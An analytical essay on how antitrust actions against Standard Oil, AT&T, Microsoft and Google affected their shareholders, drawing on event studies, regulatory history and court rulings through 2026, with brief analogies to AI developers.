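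The last column better estimates the effect of antitrust itself. All companies might suffer from a less friendly president, but those with recent mergers lost an extra 1.4 to 1.9 points on the bad days and regained similar amounts on the good ones. Baker, Frydman and Hilt (2018), an earlier version of the study, also covers companies whose merger plans had recently failed. These firms competed with the new giants, so they stood to gain from tougher enforcement, and their shares fell 2 to 3 points less than those of other companies.

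Recently merged firms may have been vulnerable to Roosevelt's arrival for some reason other than their mergers. The merger effect barely changed when the researchers controlled for links to J. P. Morgan and Standard Oil, McKinley's two largest donors, and for dependence on exports, since Roosevelt was less keen on tariffs. They could not measure each firm's exposure to labour disputes well, so it remains a possible explanation, though the response to Roosevelt's first antitrust suit makes it less likely. In February 1902 his attorney general announced, without warning, a case against Northern Securities, a company through which Morgan had combined competing railroads. Over the following days, recently merged firms lost about 1.3% relative to the rest. The published version, Baker, Frydman and Hilt (2023), retains both findings.

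The loss of 1 or 2% is an average over firms that mostly did not expect to be sued, so investors could have expected a much larger loss for a firm that was. If they had thought that one merged firm in ten would be sued, for instance, a 1.75% fall would mean that they expected a suit to cost its target 17.5% of its value. The study also leaves out Standard Oil, whose shares did not trade on the exchange.

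Over the four days combined, however, merged firms did no worse than other firms. Their gains on two of the days slightly exceeded their losses on the other two, apparently because investors believed Roosevelt's promise of continuity. He did not keep that promise for long, and his administration brought 43 antitrust cases.

The effect looks bigger in company accounts than in share prices. In the years up to 1905, the return on equity of the merged firms fell by 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points relative to the others, or about 18% of the average return in 1900. Their investment did not fall. If investors had foreseen a permanent loss of that size, the shares should have dropped by far more than 2%. Investors may have underestimated Roosevelt, the loss may have been temporary, or the accounts, which were patchy for industrial firms, may exaggerate it.

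### The case against Standard Oil

The best-known attack on Standard Oil was journalist Ida Tarbell's history of the company, which ran in *McClure's* magazine from 1902. According to the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* (2025), her father had made wooden oil barrels, a trade that tank cars destroyed, and her brother William was treasurer of a competitor, Pure Oil. William supplied her with information and checked her drafts. Reksulak and Shughart's *Tarring the Trust* (2012) traces the whole case to an alliance of rivals whom Rockefeller had hurt.

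Both accounts are hostile to antitrust law, and a rival's complaint can still be true. But each rival had more at stake than any buyer of kerosene, so under Stigler's theory we would expect rivals to do much of the organising.

At least fourteen states sued Standard in the year and a half before the federal government did. In May 1906 the Bureau of Corporations, a federal agency that investigated large companies, reported that Standard had gained an unfair advantage through railroad rebates and other methods. The Justice Department sued under the Sherman Act that November. A court also fined Standard $29 million in August 1907 for taking illegal rebates, but a higher court overturned the fine the next year. Standard offered to settle in the autumn of 1907, and the government refused.

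The trial court ruled against Standard Oil in November 1909, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling on 15 May 1911. The Court announced a "rule of reason", under which the Sherman Act prohibited only unreasonable restraints of trade, but found Standard's conduct unreasonable. The company had six months to separate into some 34 independent companies.

*The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall 2001) shows that Standard had already lost much of its dominance by 1911. Its share of American refining capacity fell from 82% in 1899 to 64% in 1911. Over roughly the same period, its share of kerosene sales fell from 85% to 75%, but kerosene was a slow-growing business. Its share fell from 85% to 66% in gasoline and from 85% to 31% in fuel oil.

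The main cause was that oil production moved away from Standard's pipelines, which served the older fields around Pennsylvania and Ohio. Texas, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Kansas and California produced 7% of the country's crude oil in 1899 and almost two-thirds in 1909. Gulf Oil, the Texas Company and others could build their own pipelines because the new fields were large and some were close to the sea.

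### Did the break-up cost shareholders anything?

The Court's order took no property from Standard's owners. Standard of New Jersey distributed its shares in the other companies to its own shareholders, so someone who had owned 1% of the whole now owned 1% of each piece. Shareholders could lose only if the pieces made less money apart than together, either because separation raised costs or because the pieces began to compete.

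The successor companies were slow to compete with one another. Each kept the refineries, pipelines and sales territory it already had, the refining companies were mostly far apart, and all of them had the same shareholders at first. *The Growth of Competition Among the Standard Oil Companies* (1967) describes how they gradually expanded into one another's territories over the next fifty years. Their combined share of refining fell to 50% by 1920, but only slightly faster than it had been falling before the break-up. Crandall finds no sign that the order lowered oil prices or raised output. He had been a consultant to Microsoft, which was fighting a break-up order when he wrote, but the market-share figures come from a standard history of the industry.

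Investors worried when the government sued. Burns (1977), in *The Competitive Effects of Trust-Busting*, found that Standard Oil's shares fell 6.5% in November 1906 after adjusting for the overall market. Crandall repeated the calculation using the Dow Jones average to measure the market and found a 10.9% fall.

| Event | Abnormal return that month | Abnormal return over six months |
|---|---|---|
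| Government sues, November 1906 | −10.9% | −5.8% |
| Trial court orders dissolution, November 1909 | −3.8% | +1.6% |
| Supreme Court upholds the order, May 1911 | −2.0% | −4.1% (four months only) |

The last column adds up to a loss of about 8%, or some $55 million at the company's 1911 value. Separate tests in *Titan Agonistes* (Reksulak, Shughart and colleagues, 2004) found no statistically significant abnormal return around any major event in the case. The results are compatible, because ordinary swings in one company's share price can easily hide a loss of a few per cent. *Titan Agonistes* concludes that investors expected the remedy to be ineffective.

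Standard's shares rose steeply after the ruling, and Burns found that the rebound exceeded the fall in 1906. Global Financial Data's *Goodbye to a Legacy* puts the share price at about $650 before the ruling and $1,100 by August 1912. It puts the combined value of the parent and its former subsidiaries at $665 million in 1911 and $1,263 million in 1913. Rockefeller's fortune reportedly grew from about $300 million to more than $900 million between the ruling and the end of 1913.

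The near-doubling in the value of Standard's shares is a better guide to how its owners fared than the tripling of Rockefeller's fortune, which is often cited in arguments against antitrust. The whole company gained about $600 million in value, and Rockefeller owned roughly a quarter of it, so his shares would have made him about $150 million, too little to explain the tripling. The rest of the estimated increase must have come from dividends, other investments or errors in the estimates of his wealth.

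An ineffective remedy can explain why the shares did not fall, but not why they almost doubled. The spread of cars may be one reason, since gasoline prices nearly doubled between October 1911 and January 1913 and Standard's successors sold a great deal of gasoline. Standard had also published no annual reports, so investors may have learned what its parts were worth only once they could trade them. The ruling may also simply have ended years of uncertainty. *Titan Agonistes* tested these explanations and found support for none of them. Comparing the successors' share prices with those of Gulf and the Texas Company, which sold into the same oil boom without being broken up, would help separate the effect of the break-up from that of the boom.

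The break-up may even have helped shareholders. William Burton, a chemist at the company's Indiana subsidiary, had worked on thermal cracking, a process that more than doubled the gasoline obtainable from a barrel of crude. According to the oil historian Daniel Yergin, headquarters in New York thought his plan to build it at scale was foolhardy, and the Indiana company went ahead only after it became independent. No one in this debate has measured how much the process contributed to the share prices.

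The 1911 order seems to have cost shareholders very little, but politics could have cost them a good deal earlier. Bittlingmayer points out that Standard's share price fell 22% in the year before the suit, while the market was flat. Newspapers, state attorneys and the Bureau of Corporations were attacking the company that year, so much of the damage may have come before the event that Burns and Crandall measured. If politics caused the entire fall, it cost shareholders about a fifth of the value of their shares, at least for a time.

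The earlier slump also complicates another of Crandall's results. He finds that Standard's shares did much better than his model predicts over the whole period from the suit to the dissolution, and he takes this as a sign that investors weren't troubled. But he estimated the model from the months before the suit. If those months included the slump, the model may have predicted that the shares would keep lagging the market, and an average performance would then have looked like a gain.

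Some of that 22% may reflect the growth of rivals, which the law may also have helped. Pratt (1980), in *The Petroleum Industry in Transition*, argues that Texas used its antitrust and corporation laws to restrain Standard in the new oilfields, which hastened the rise of Gulf and the Texas Company. Standard had bought earlier rivals, but it could not do so freely in Texas. Crandall replies that a Texas law can't explain why Standard also failed to dominate Oklahoma or California, which seems a fair objection. New oil would have brought in new competitors under any government. But Texas probably made them stronger, and an event study of the federal case would not capture that loss to Standard's owners.

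Standard was also unusually easy to break up because it consisted of companies that already had their own names, managers and assets. Crandall collected 423 monopolisation cases that the American government won or settled between 1890 and 1996. Courts ordered a break-up or the sale of assets in 63 of them, and only three of those involved a single firm that had not conspired with others or grown by merger. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly grew as single firms, so a court would find no ready-made parts like Standard of Indiana. A break-up would therefore be less likely than the oil case suggests but might do more damage to the owners.

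### Did trust-busting depress the stock market?

Many businessmen thought Roosevelt's campaign was hurting everyone. The Dow fell 25.6% between 1 August and late October 1907, a period that included the fine on Standard and the refusal to settle. Newspapers called the fall Roosevelt's panic, while Roosevelt blamed "certain malefactors of great wealth".

Bittlingmayer compared the number of federal antitrust cases filed each month in 1904–14 with ten share indexes. Each additional case in a month was associated with a cumulative fall of 1–3% in the main indexes. The fall often started before the filing, which he attributes to leaks about investigations. The result held under Roosevelt and his successors, and after adjusting for industrial production. Even the indexes for industries with no defendants fell. In a companion study of 1904–44, Bittlingmayer (1992) found that the Dow fell 0.5–1.9%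 for each case.

These estimates look too large to be entirely due to antitrust. If each case lowered the market by 1%, Roosevelt's 43 cases would have left it about 35% lower than without them. Yet when investors learned that McKinley was dying and Roosevelt would take over, average prices fell about 5% and recovered most of that the next trading day. Investors could hardly have predicted 43 cases in 1901, but the gap between 5% and 35% is still very wide.

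More likely, the same conditions produced both the lawsuits and the falling prices. Hard times make the public angrier at large companies, and an administration under pressure may then file more cases. Bittlingmayer himself asks whether antitrust policy arises independently of the economy. For 1907, Roosevelt's biographer William Harbaugh blames an international overextension of credit. It is also unclear why suits against monopolists should hurt their customers. When the government sued U.S. Steel in 1911, shares of companies that bought its steel rose strongly, according to a 1995 study that Baker and colleagues cite.

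Bittlingmayer also lists how the Dow moved on 28 days with important news about the trusts. The Dow fell 3.05% on the day of the U.S. Steel suit but rose 2.29% on the day the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, perhaps because the rule of reason reassured other large companies. It fell 0.42% on average over the 28 days, less than one standard error from zero. But the daily swings were about three times as large as usual. That may partly reflect how he chose the days, but it suggests that investors cared a great deal about trust policy and that the news was often better than they had feared.

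## The Bell telephone monopoly, 1907–1984

Standard Oil fought the government in court and lost. American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), which owned about half of the country's telephones in 1907, offered a bargain instead. It would let public commissions supervise its prices, and in return it expected them to keep rivals out and allow it a steady profit. The bargain held in some form until AT&T broke up in 1984. It limited the owners' earnings and protected the company from competition. After 1956 it also kept the company out of other industries, including computing.

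### Why AT&T asked for regulation

AT&T was the parent of the Bell System, whose companies ran local telephone exchanges and long-distance lines and made their own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric. Its early monopoly depended on Alexander Graham Bell's patents. When the main ones expired in 1893 and 1894, independent companies entered the market, starting with the small towns and farming areas that the Bell System had ignored. By 1902 telephone companies were competing in more than half of all cities with over 5,000 people (Janson and Yoo, *The Wires Go to War*, 2013). Revenue per telephone fell from $90 in 1894 to $43 in 1907, and Gabel's *Federalism* attributes most of the fall to competition. AT&T's profits and share price fell too. In 1907 J. P. Morgan's banking group took control and made Theodore Vail president.

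Under Vail, AT&T stopped trying to outbuild the independents and bought those that would sell. It divided the market with others, withdrawing from a town if the independent there promised not to expand and agreed to connect to AT&T's long-distance lines. Rival systems usually did not connect with each other, so many businesses rented two telephones, and AT&T advertised heavily against this inconvenience. Vail argued that only a single system could link every telephone in the country, and that public regulation could replace competition. According to *For Public Control*, a newspaper report of the time, Vail surprised financiers by telling shareholders that regulation was permanent and should be.

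Customers had benefited from competition. Janson and Yoo report that those who rented both lines could typically reach five to ten times as many people as under the old monopoly, and paid less for the two lines than one had cost before.

AT&T began asking for state regulation in 1906, a year before Vail took over. Gabel argues that it wanted to protect its profits in large cities. New York and Chicago supplied about 35% of its local companies' earnings. AT&T earned 13–16% on its capital there, against a cost of capital of about 5%, because officials did not want a second company digging up the streets. Local business associations resented these profits and pressed for price control. The profits would be harder for a state commission to notice than for a city regulator, because the commission would see them averaged with low earnings from towns where AT&T faced rivals.

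AT&T was the leading supporter of the telephone law in Wisconsin, the first state to regulate telephones comprehensively. It offered to open its books and expected the legislature to keep rivals out of Milwaukee in exchange. Ordinary customers had little to do with regulation. When New York held hearings on the subject in 1909, no member of the public appeared at the hearings outside New York City. This fits well with Stigler's theory that producers obtain the regulation they want, although large business customers also wanted a single system.

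### Nationalisation averted, then tried

Independent telephone companies complained that AT&T's purchases violated the Sherman Act, but nationalisation was a more serious threat. Britain had nationalised its telephones in 1911, and on 1 December 1913 Postmaster General Albert Burleson revealed that the Post Office was studying whether to do the same in the United States. Later that month AT&T settled the antitrust complaints with the Kingsbury Commitment, in which it promised to stop buying direct competitors, to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union and to connect independents to its long-distance lines.

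Many historians consider the settlement weak because AT&T kept everything it had already bought. Janson and Yoo think it slowed consolidation more than its critics allow. The settlement also drew President Woodrow Wilson's attention away from public ownership, so AT&T gave up some growth but avoided a much larger risk.

The government took over the telephone system on 31 July 1918 as a wartime measure. Vail reportedly felt helpless, but the president of Western Union called the takeover AT&T's salvation because the government could raise its rates. Under a generous contract, the government promised to pay AT&T's taxes, keep its dividend at $8 a share and cover any losses. Burleson authorised installation charges of $5 to $15, which AT&T had long wanted. He also believed in a single national system and approved 34 mergers between competing telephone companies. The higher rates were unpopular,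 and the government returned the system after a year.

Janson and Yoo conclude that Burleson, more than Vail, drove the return to monopoly. Congress furthered that return in 1921 by letting the Interstate Commerce Commission approve mergers between telephone companies. The commission had held power over interstate telephone rates since 1910 but had done little with it. The Communications Act of 1934 moved that power to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Gabel attributes the Act mainly to the Depression and to unease about one firm's power. The FCC did not open the industry to competition, and by 1956 AT&T controlled 98% of long-distance facilities and 85% of local ones.

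### How regulators set a return

Regulators set Bell's total revenue by a simple rule:

$$\text{permitted revenue} = \text{operating costs} + \text{allowed return} \times \text{capital base}$$

Suppose a telephone company has plant worth $1 billion and spends $300 million a year on wages, repairs, depreciation and taxes. If the regulator allows a return of 8%, or $80 million, the company may collect $380 million. If it collects $400 million, the regulator can order it to cut its rates, and if its costs rise to $320 million, it can ask for higher ones. The company therefore can't increase its profits for long by charging more, but it also can't easily lose money as long as its customers have no other provider.

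Valuing the plant was the hard part. State commissions inherited the railroads' standard of a fair return on fair value, so they had to estimate what it would cost to replace everything. Accountants who appraised New York Telephone's property in New York City in 1914 expected to price almost 25 million items. Minnesota spent $1 million and three years on an appraisal that came out only 4% above the figure in the company's books. Regulating AI developers as utilities would involve the same task, but with chips and models that lose their value much faster than telephone poles.

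After this work, few commissions had the staff to study what each service cost. That suited AT&T, which did its own cost studies and kept them out of the public record. Commissions capped the total that customers paid, but AT&T had wide freedom to decide how to divide it among them.

### Too much capital

A cap on the percentage return also changes what a company buys. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, modelled a monopoly that maximises profit subject to

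$$\frac{pq - wL}{K} \le s, \qquad s > r.$$

Here $p$ is the price, $q$ the quantity sold, $w$ the wage, $L$ labour and $K$ capital. The allowed return is $s$, and $r$ is the cost of capital, meaning what lenders and shareholders require. A company that minimises its costs adds machines until the extra output from capital, divided by the extra output from labour, equals $r/w$. The regulated company goes further, until

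$$\frac{MP_K}{MP_L} = \frac{1}{w}\left[r - \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}(s - r)\right],$$

in which $MP$ stands for the extra output from one more unit of capital or labour, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how tightly the cap binds. The term in brackets is smaller than $r$, so the company behaves as if capital were cheaper than it really is.

The reason is that each extra dollar of capital raises the profit the company may earn. If the company in the example above has a 6% cost of capital, its owners earn $20 million a year more than the capital costs. If it spent another $100 million on machines that reduced its other costs by $5 million a year, the extra capital would cost $6 million a year, so the machines would waste $1 million. But the regulator would allow revenue of $295 million plus 8% of $1,100 million, or $383 million. Customers would pay $3 million more, which would cover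 the $1 million waste and give the owners an extra $2 million.

Averch and Johnson also found that a regulated company has an incentive to expand into other regulated markets, even at a loss, because its capital there adds to the same rate base. The company could drive out lower-cost rivals this way. They applied the argument to telephones and telegraphs.

The lecture notes *The Averch-Johnson Effect* correct some common conclusions from the model. The waste grows as a regulator lowers $s$ towards $r$, because a company that earns a smaller margin on each dollar of capital needs more capital to make the same profit. If $s$ equals $r$, the company has no reason to prefer one way of producing over another. The extra capital need not raise output, since the company may use fewer workers or buy plant that does nothing useful. Slow regulators reduce the problem, because a company that cuts its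 costs between rate reviews keeps the savings until the next one.

Economists tested the theory mainly on electricity companies, whose power stations are easier to compare than telephone networks. In the 1970s, studies by Courville, Spann and Petersen found excess capital, and one by Boyes found none. According to the lecture notes, the evidence broadly supports the theory, but differences between power stations complicate it. The notes also report that American utilities seldom charged more at busy times. Such pricing would have reduced the plant they needed, and therefore their permitted profit. The effect is probably real, but nobody has shown how much it cost Bell's customers.

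### A ceiling in good times, a floor in bad ones

Bell's returns varied a great deal by period and by type of service.

| Service and period | Return on capital | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Chicago, early 1900s | 13–16% earned | Cost of capital about 5% |
| Long-distance lines, 1913–35 | 10.9% earned | |
| Local companies, 1913–35 | 6.7% earned | |
| Interstate service, 1967 | 7–7.5% allowed, about 8.5% earned | Interest on Bell's existing debt 4% |
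| Interstate service, 1972 | 8.5% allowed | Interest on existing debt 6%, on new bonds 7.5% |
| Interstate service, 1976 | 9.5–10% allowed | Consumer prices rose about 9% a year to 1981 |
| Interstate service, 1981 | 12.5–13% allowed | Top-rated corporate bonds yielded about 14% |

Being a regulated monopoly protected AT&T most during the Depression. The company paid a dividend of $9 a share every year from 1922 to 1958, while dividends across the American stock market fell by more than half between 1930 and 1933. Its share price still collapsed after 1929, though by less than the Dow. A monopoly that could ask for higher rates was much safer than most businesses, although regulation did not guarantee this income.

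AT&T also sometimes earned more than the ceiling allowed. Its interstate earnings in 1967 were about a percentage point above the range the FCC had just set, and an entry for the FCC's *AT&T earnings on interstate and foreign services during 1978* (1984) records another excess. Bell had about $30 billion of plant in the late 1960s, so an extra tenth of a percentage point of return was worth $30 million a year to investors. It cost customers about $60 million, because Bell had to pay tax on the extra profit.

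Inflation made the FCC's ceiling on AT&T's return more restrictive. In November 1970 AT&T asked for a return of 9.5%, citing the higher cost of debt and equity. The FCC granted a first rate increase of $250 million in January 1971 and raised the allowed return to 8.5% in November 1972. Time's *A Present for Ma Bell* put the gain from the second decision at $145 million a year before tax. But most of the increase went to lenders. Lee, an FCC commissioner, noted that the average interest rate on Bell's existing debt had risen from 4% to 6% since 1967. If debt supplied half of the capital in both years, shareholders would have earned 11% on their equity both with a 7.5% return in 1967 and with an 8.5% return in 1972.

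Quello, another commissioner, noted in 1981 that interstate telephone rates had risen by 5% since 1976 and consumer prices by 53%. An allowed return of 9.5% on the original cost of the plant was then worth less than 1% a year after inflation. Even after the increase to 12.75% in 1981, the allowed return was below the yield on new top-rated bonds. Bell nevertheless planned to spend $18–19 billion on construction that year. The Averch-Johnson incentive to overinvest should have disappeared once capital cost more than the allowed return, so this spending probably reflects Bell's duty to serve a growing number of customers.

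AT&T's shares cost less in 1980 than at their peak in 1964, although the S&P 500 had risen by more than half. AT&T's above-average dividends made up some of the difference. Regulated returns were therefore most valuable to owners when prices were falling or the economy was weak. During inflation, owners did worse than the market, as railroad owners had in the 1910s.

### The 1956 consent decree

In January 1949 the government sued AT&T for monopolising telephone equipment. Western Electric made more than 90% of it, and the local Bell companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric. The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split the manufacturer into three competing firms.

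The Defense Department helped AT&T avoid a forced separation from Western Electric, because the department depended on AT&T's research subsidiary, Bell Labs, for work on radar and nuclear weapons. The Secretary of Defense wrote that the separation would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The Attorney General invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it no real injury, and AT&T sent a list in 1954. The consent decree of January 1956, a court-approved settlement, largely followed that list. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license all its existing patents free of charge, with exceptions for three companies that already had exchange agreements, and it could not enter any business other than telecommunications.

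Investors appear to have welcomed the settlement. The 2017 working-paper version of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues) compares AT&T's shares with those of other companies in the Dow. The two moved together from 1948 until late 1952. Early in 1954 AT&T's shares rose about 11% relative to the others, with a sharp jump in the month when its managers discussed a settlement with the Attorney General. The shares hardly moved when the decree came, presumably because investors already expected it. But if relief from the lawsuit explains the whole rise, the shares should have fallen when the government sued, and they did not. Investors may already have feared a suit before 1948, or part of the rise may have had another cause.

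The decree made 7,820 patents free, about 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. To measure how much other inventors used them, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often later patents cited Bell's. They matched 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with 70,180 other patents from the same years and technology classes that had received the same number of citations by 1949. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited each Bell patent 0.020 more times a year than expected from the comparison group, a 17% increase over the expected rate of 0.115.

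A general surge in electronics could have produced the same pattern, so the researchers also looked at four companies that the free licences did not affect, among them General Electric and RCA. These companies made 12% of citations to Bell patents, and their citations did not increase. Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. The working paper puts the value of the additional patents at up to $5.7 billion in today's money, and the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) gives $5.8 billion for the published version. Both are upper limits, because they assume that no one would have made the later inventions without Bell's patents.

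Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found a lasting increase in innovation after Bell's patents became free, but only outside telecommunications. The government had brought the case to open up the telephone equipment market, but nothing changed there. Rivals could now use Bell's technology, but the local Bell companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Proposals to make AI developers share their technology could have the same limitation, because free patents are of little use to a competitor who can't reach customers.

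Bell's research did not suffer much. Bell filed slightly fewer patents than would be expected from the record of similar companies, but the staff of Bell Labs grew from 6,000 in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965. Regulators let Bell recover its costs and earn a return on its capital, so it had little reason to cut back. However, it shifted its research towards telephones, the only business still open to it.

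### The 1984 divestiture

AT&T's protection from competition weakened in the 1970s. According to GAO (1981), a report by the government's auditors, the FCC had opened equipment manufacturing to competition, with the courts' support. Companies such as MCI also began to sell long-distance service. AT&T still could not sell anything outside telecommunications, so the old bargain had become a worse deal for the company. The Justice Department sued again in November 1974, arguing that AT&T used its control of local exchanges to shut out competitors.

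In January 1982 AT&T agreed to a break-up that took effect on 1 January 1984. The company gave up its 22 local operating companies, which held about three-quarters of its assets and became seven regional companies. AT&T kept the long-distance lines, Western Electric and Bell Labs. In exchange, the government lifted the 1956 ban on AT&T entering other businesses.

Shareholders kept their AT&T shares and received one share in each regional company for every ten they held. As with Standard Oil, the break-up took no property from them. The regional companies kept their local monopolies and regulated returns. An investor who kept the shares in all eight companies appears to have beaten the S&P 500 over the rest of the 1980s. Falling interest rates raised the value of any company with steady dividends, so this doesn't prove the break-up helped shareholders, but it is hard to find a large loss to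 them.

### Did regulation protect Bell or hold it back?

Rincon Cruz (2021), in *A New Gilded Age?*, argues that American antitrust action has usually come with other regulation, which has overwhelmingly helped established companies. The paper names AT&T as an example, but its evidence comes from railroads and Standard Oil. Bell's history supports the claim better than Standard's does. AT&T campaigned for state commissions to keep rivals out of Milwaukee, and the Postmaster General ordered the industry to consolidate. In 1956 the government let AT&T keep Western Electric after suing to separate the two.

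Regulation probably raised profits for Bell's owners until the inflation of the 1970s. Without political intervention, Bell would have faced more of the competition that had roughly halved revenue per telephone by 1907. Its long-distance business later earned 10.9% a year for more than two decades under regulators who mostly left it alone. The argument is weaker for the big cities, where AT&T had earned 13–16% without state commissions. But those profits depended on city governments that refused to license a competitor, and they were provoking demands for tougher control.

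Outside telephones, the decree did cost Bell an uncertain amount. Bell lost royalties of 1–6% of the sales price on products that used its patents, and 58% of those patents had their main use in other industries. Bell Labs had invented the transistor in 1947, and Gordon Moore, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, credited the 1949 suit with letting the independent semiconductor industry get started. But Bell's loss can't be measured by the value newcomers created, because a telephone monopoly might never have built their products.

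After 1984, AT&T lost money on its own computers. It bought the computer maker NCR in 1991 for about $7.5 billion and spun it off five years later at a much lower value. This record suggests that AT&T would not have made much from computers if it had started earlier, but by then its competitors had been in the business for decades. It could have expected a better result in 1956, when the industry was just beginning and it had Bell's scientists, patents and access to capital.

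## Antitrust action against Big Tech, 1998–2026

In 2000, sixteen years after the breakup of the Bell System, an American judge ordered Microsoft to split up, but an appeals court cancelled the order before it took effect. Since 2020 the US government has sued Google (twice), Meta, Amazon and Apple. It won both cases against Google, but the judges refused to break the company up, and it lost to Meta. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts the government's record in trying to break up large technology companies at 0–3. European regulators have imposed fines and detailed rules on the same companies. The companies' shareholders have lost little so far, although some possible costs are hard to measure.

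### Microsoft and the rise of Google

In the 1990s Microsoft's Windows ran more than 90% of personal computers. Netscape's web browser threatened that position because developers could write programs that ran inside a browser on any operating system. Microsoft responded by giving away its own browser, Internet Explorer, and building it into Windows. Its contracts with computer makers and internet providers also shut Netscape out of the main ways people got a browser. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in May 1998.

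Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled against Microsoft on 3 April 2000, and in June he ordered it to separate Windows from its other software. A year later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed that Microsoft had protected its monopoly illegally, but it cancelled the break-up order and removed Jackson from the case for talking to reporters about it. According to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), the appeals court told the lower court to assess whether the link between Microsoft's conduct and its dominance was strong enough to justify a break-up. The lower court never had to decide, because President George W. Bush's administration dropped its demand for a break-up and settled in November 2001.

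The settlement barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that installed rival software and required it to disclose technical information that other developers needed to make their programs work with Windows. These terms lasted, with extensions, until 2011.

Investors had feared a worse outcome for Microsoft. Its shares fell 14.5%, or about $80 billion, on 3 April 2000, after settlement talks collapsed over the weekend and a few hours before Jackson published his ruling. The abnormal return was about −15% against the S&P 500, which rose slightly that day, but only about −7% against the Nasdaq, which fell 7.6%. The Nasdaq figure probably understates the loss, because Microsoft made up a good part of that index. The dot-com crash then pulled down technology shares generally, which makes it hard to tell how much Microsoft regained when the break-up order was overturned.

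The case may have hurt Microsoft more by making it cautious. Google, founded a few months after the suit was filed, had 80% of American searches by 2009. Microsoft could have obstructed Google through Internet Explorer, which had more than 90% of the browser market in the early 2000s. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said in 2019 that without the case the company would have focused more on phones, and people would now be using Windows on them instead of Google's Android. The settlement also helped Google directly. In 2007 Google complained that the search function in Windows Vista put rival search programs at a disadvantage, and Microsoft agreed to change it after officials reviewed the complaint under the settlement.

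Gates has a reason to blame a lawsuit for a business failure. Microsoft made its own search engine the default in Internet Explorer, but most people used Google anyway. Until 2005 Microsoft relied on other companies' search technology, and by then Google was well ahead. The appeals court's ruling had also made it risky for Microsoft to shut out rivals, with or without a settlement. The case probably did restrain Microsoft somewhat, but nobody knows how much it contributed to Google's success. If it accounted for even a few per cent, it cost Microsoft's owners far more than any fine.

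### Google's payments for default search

The Justice Department and eleven states brought a similar case against Google in October 2020 over its deals to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google paid Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and the wireless carriers a share of its advertising revenue to be the default, usually exclusively. These payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times all its other search-related costs. About half of American searches went through the products covered by these deals, so rivals received few searches and little of the click data that improves a search engine. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had maintained its monopoly illegally.

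The government asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, to leave open a later sale of Android, and to ban almost all payments to distributors. He refused all three. He wrote in the *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that the government had "overreached" in seeking the sales, because Google had not used Chrome or Android to carry out the illegal restraints. He did ban exclusive contracts and limited default deals to one year at a time. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search index and user data, and sell them search results while they build their own technology. These remedies last six years.

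Mehta accepted that a payment ban might open up the market, but he expected it to hurt the companies that received the payments. Mozilla feared that losing the money could put its Firefox browser out of business. He also thought a ban might raise Google's profits at first. Apple had said that Google was still the best choice for its customers, so it would probably keep Google as the default even without payment. That alone would save Google tens of billions of dollars, since it had paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022.

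By a rough calculation, a ban would hurt Google only if more than 36% of the searches in Apple's Safari browser moved elsewhere. Google's chief executive has confirmed that Apple received 36% of the revenue from those searches, and under a ban Google would keep all the revenue from the searches it retained. The government's economist predicted that 31% of the market could move to rivals. If all of that came from the half of searches that the contracts covered, about 60% of those searches would move, and Google would lose a lot of money. Mehta found the prediction too speculative, but he said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

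Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice in January 2026 and wants the D.C. Circuit to overturn the whole ruling. The Department of Justice wants the payment ban. It argues that a court must first restore competition and may weigh harm to third parties only when choosing between remedies that would restore it. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. A decision is therefore likely in 2027, almost seven years after the government sued.

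### Google's advertising exchange

The second case, filed in January 2023, concerns advertising on other companies' websites. Google owns DFP, the software that many publishers use to manage their advertising space, and AdX, the exchange on which advertisers bid for it. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally tied the two products by requiring publishers to use DFP if they wanted full access to the advertisers on AdX.

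The government wanted Google to sell its ad exchange, AdX, and its ad server for publishers, DFP. Judge Brinkema announced on 2 September 2026 that she would not order this, and she published her reasons two weeks later. According to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*, she found a sale "neither realistic nor needed". *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) describes several of her reasons: separating the products would be complex, the government had no committed buyer, and she thought conduct rules would achieve the same result. Google must now connect AdX and DFP to rival systems on equal terms and share bidding data, and its tool for smaller advertisers may not favour its own exchange. These rules last six years, while the government had asked for fifteen.

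The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief". In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) disagrees, arguing that both judges found that Google had broken the law and then let it keep the tools it had used to do so. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases. Montoya notes that most of the new rules were uncontroversial and that Google itself proposed some of them. A company is unlikely to propose a rule that would cost it much. The Justice Department replies that Google offered these concessions only under pressure at trial. That may well be true, but the concessions could still cost Google little.

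### Meta, Amazon and Apple

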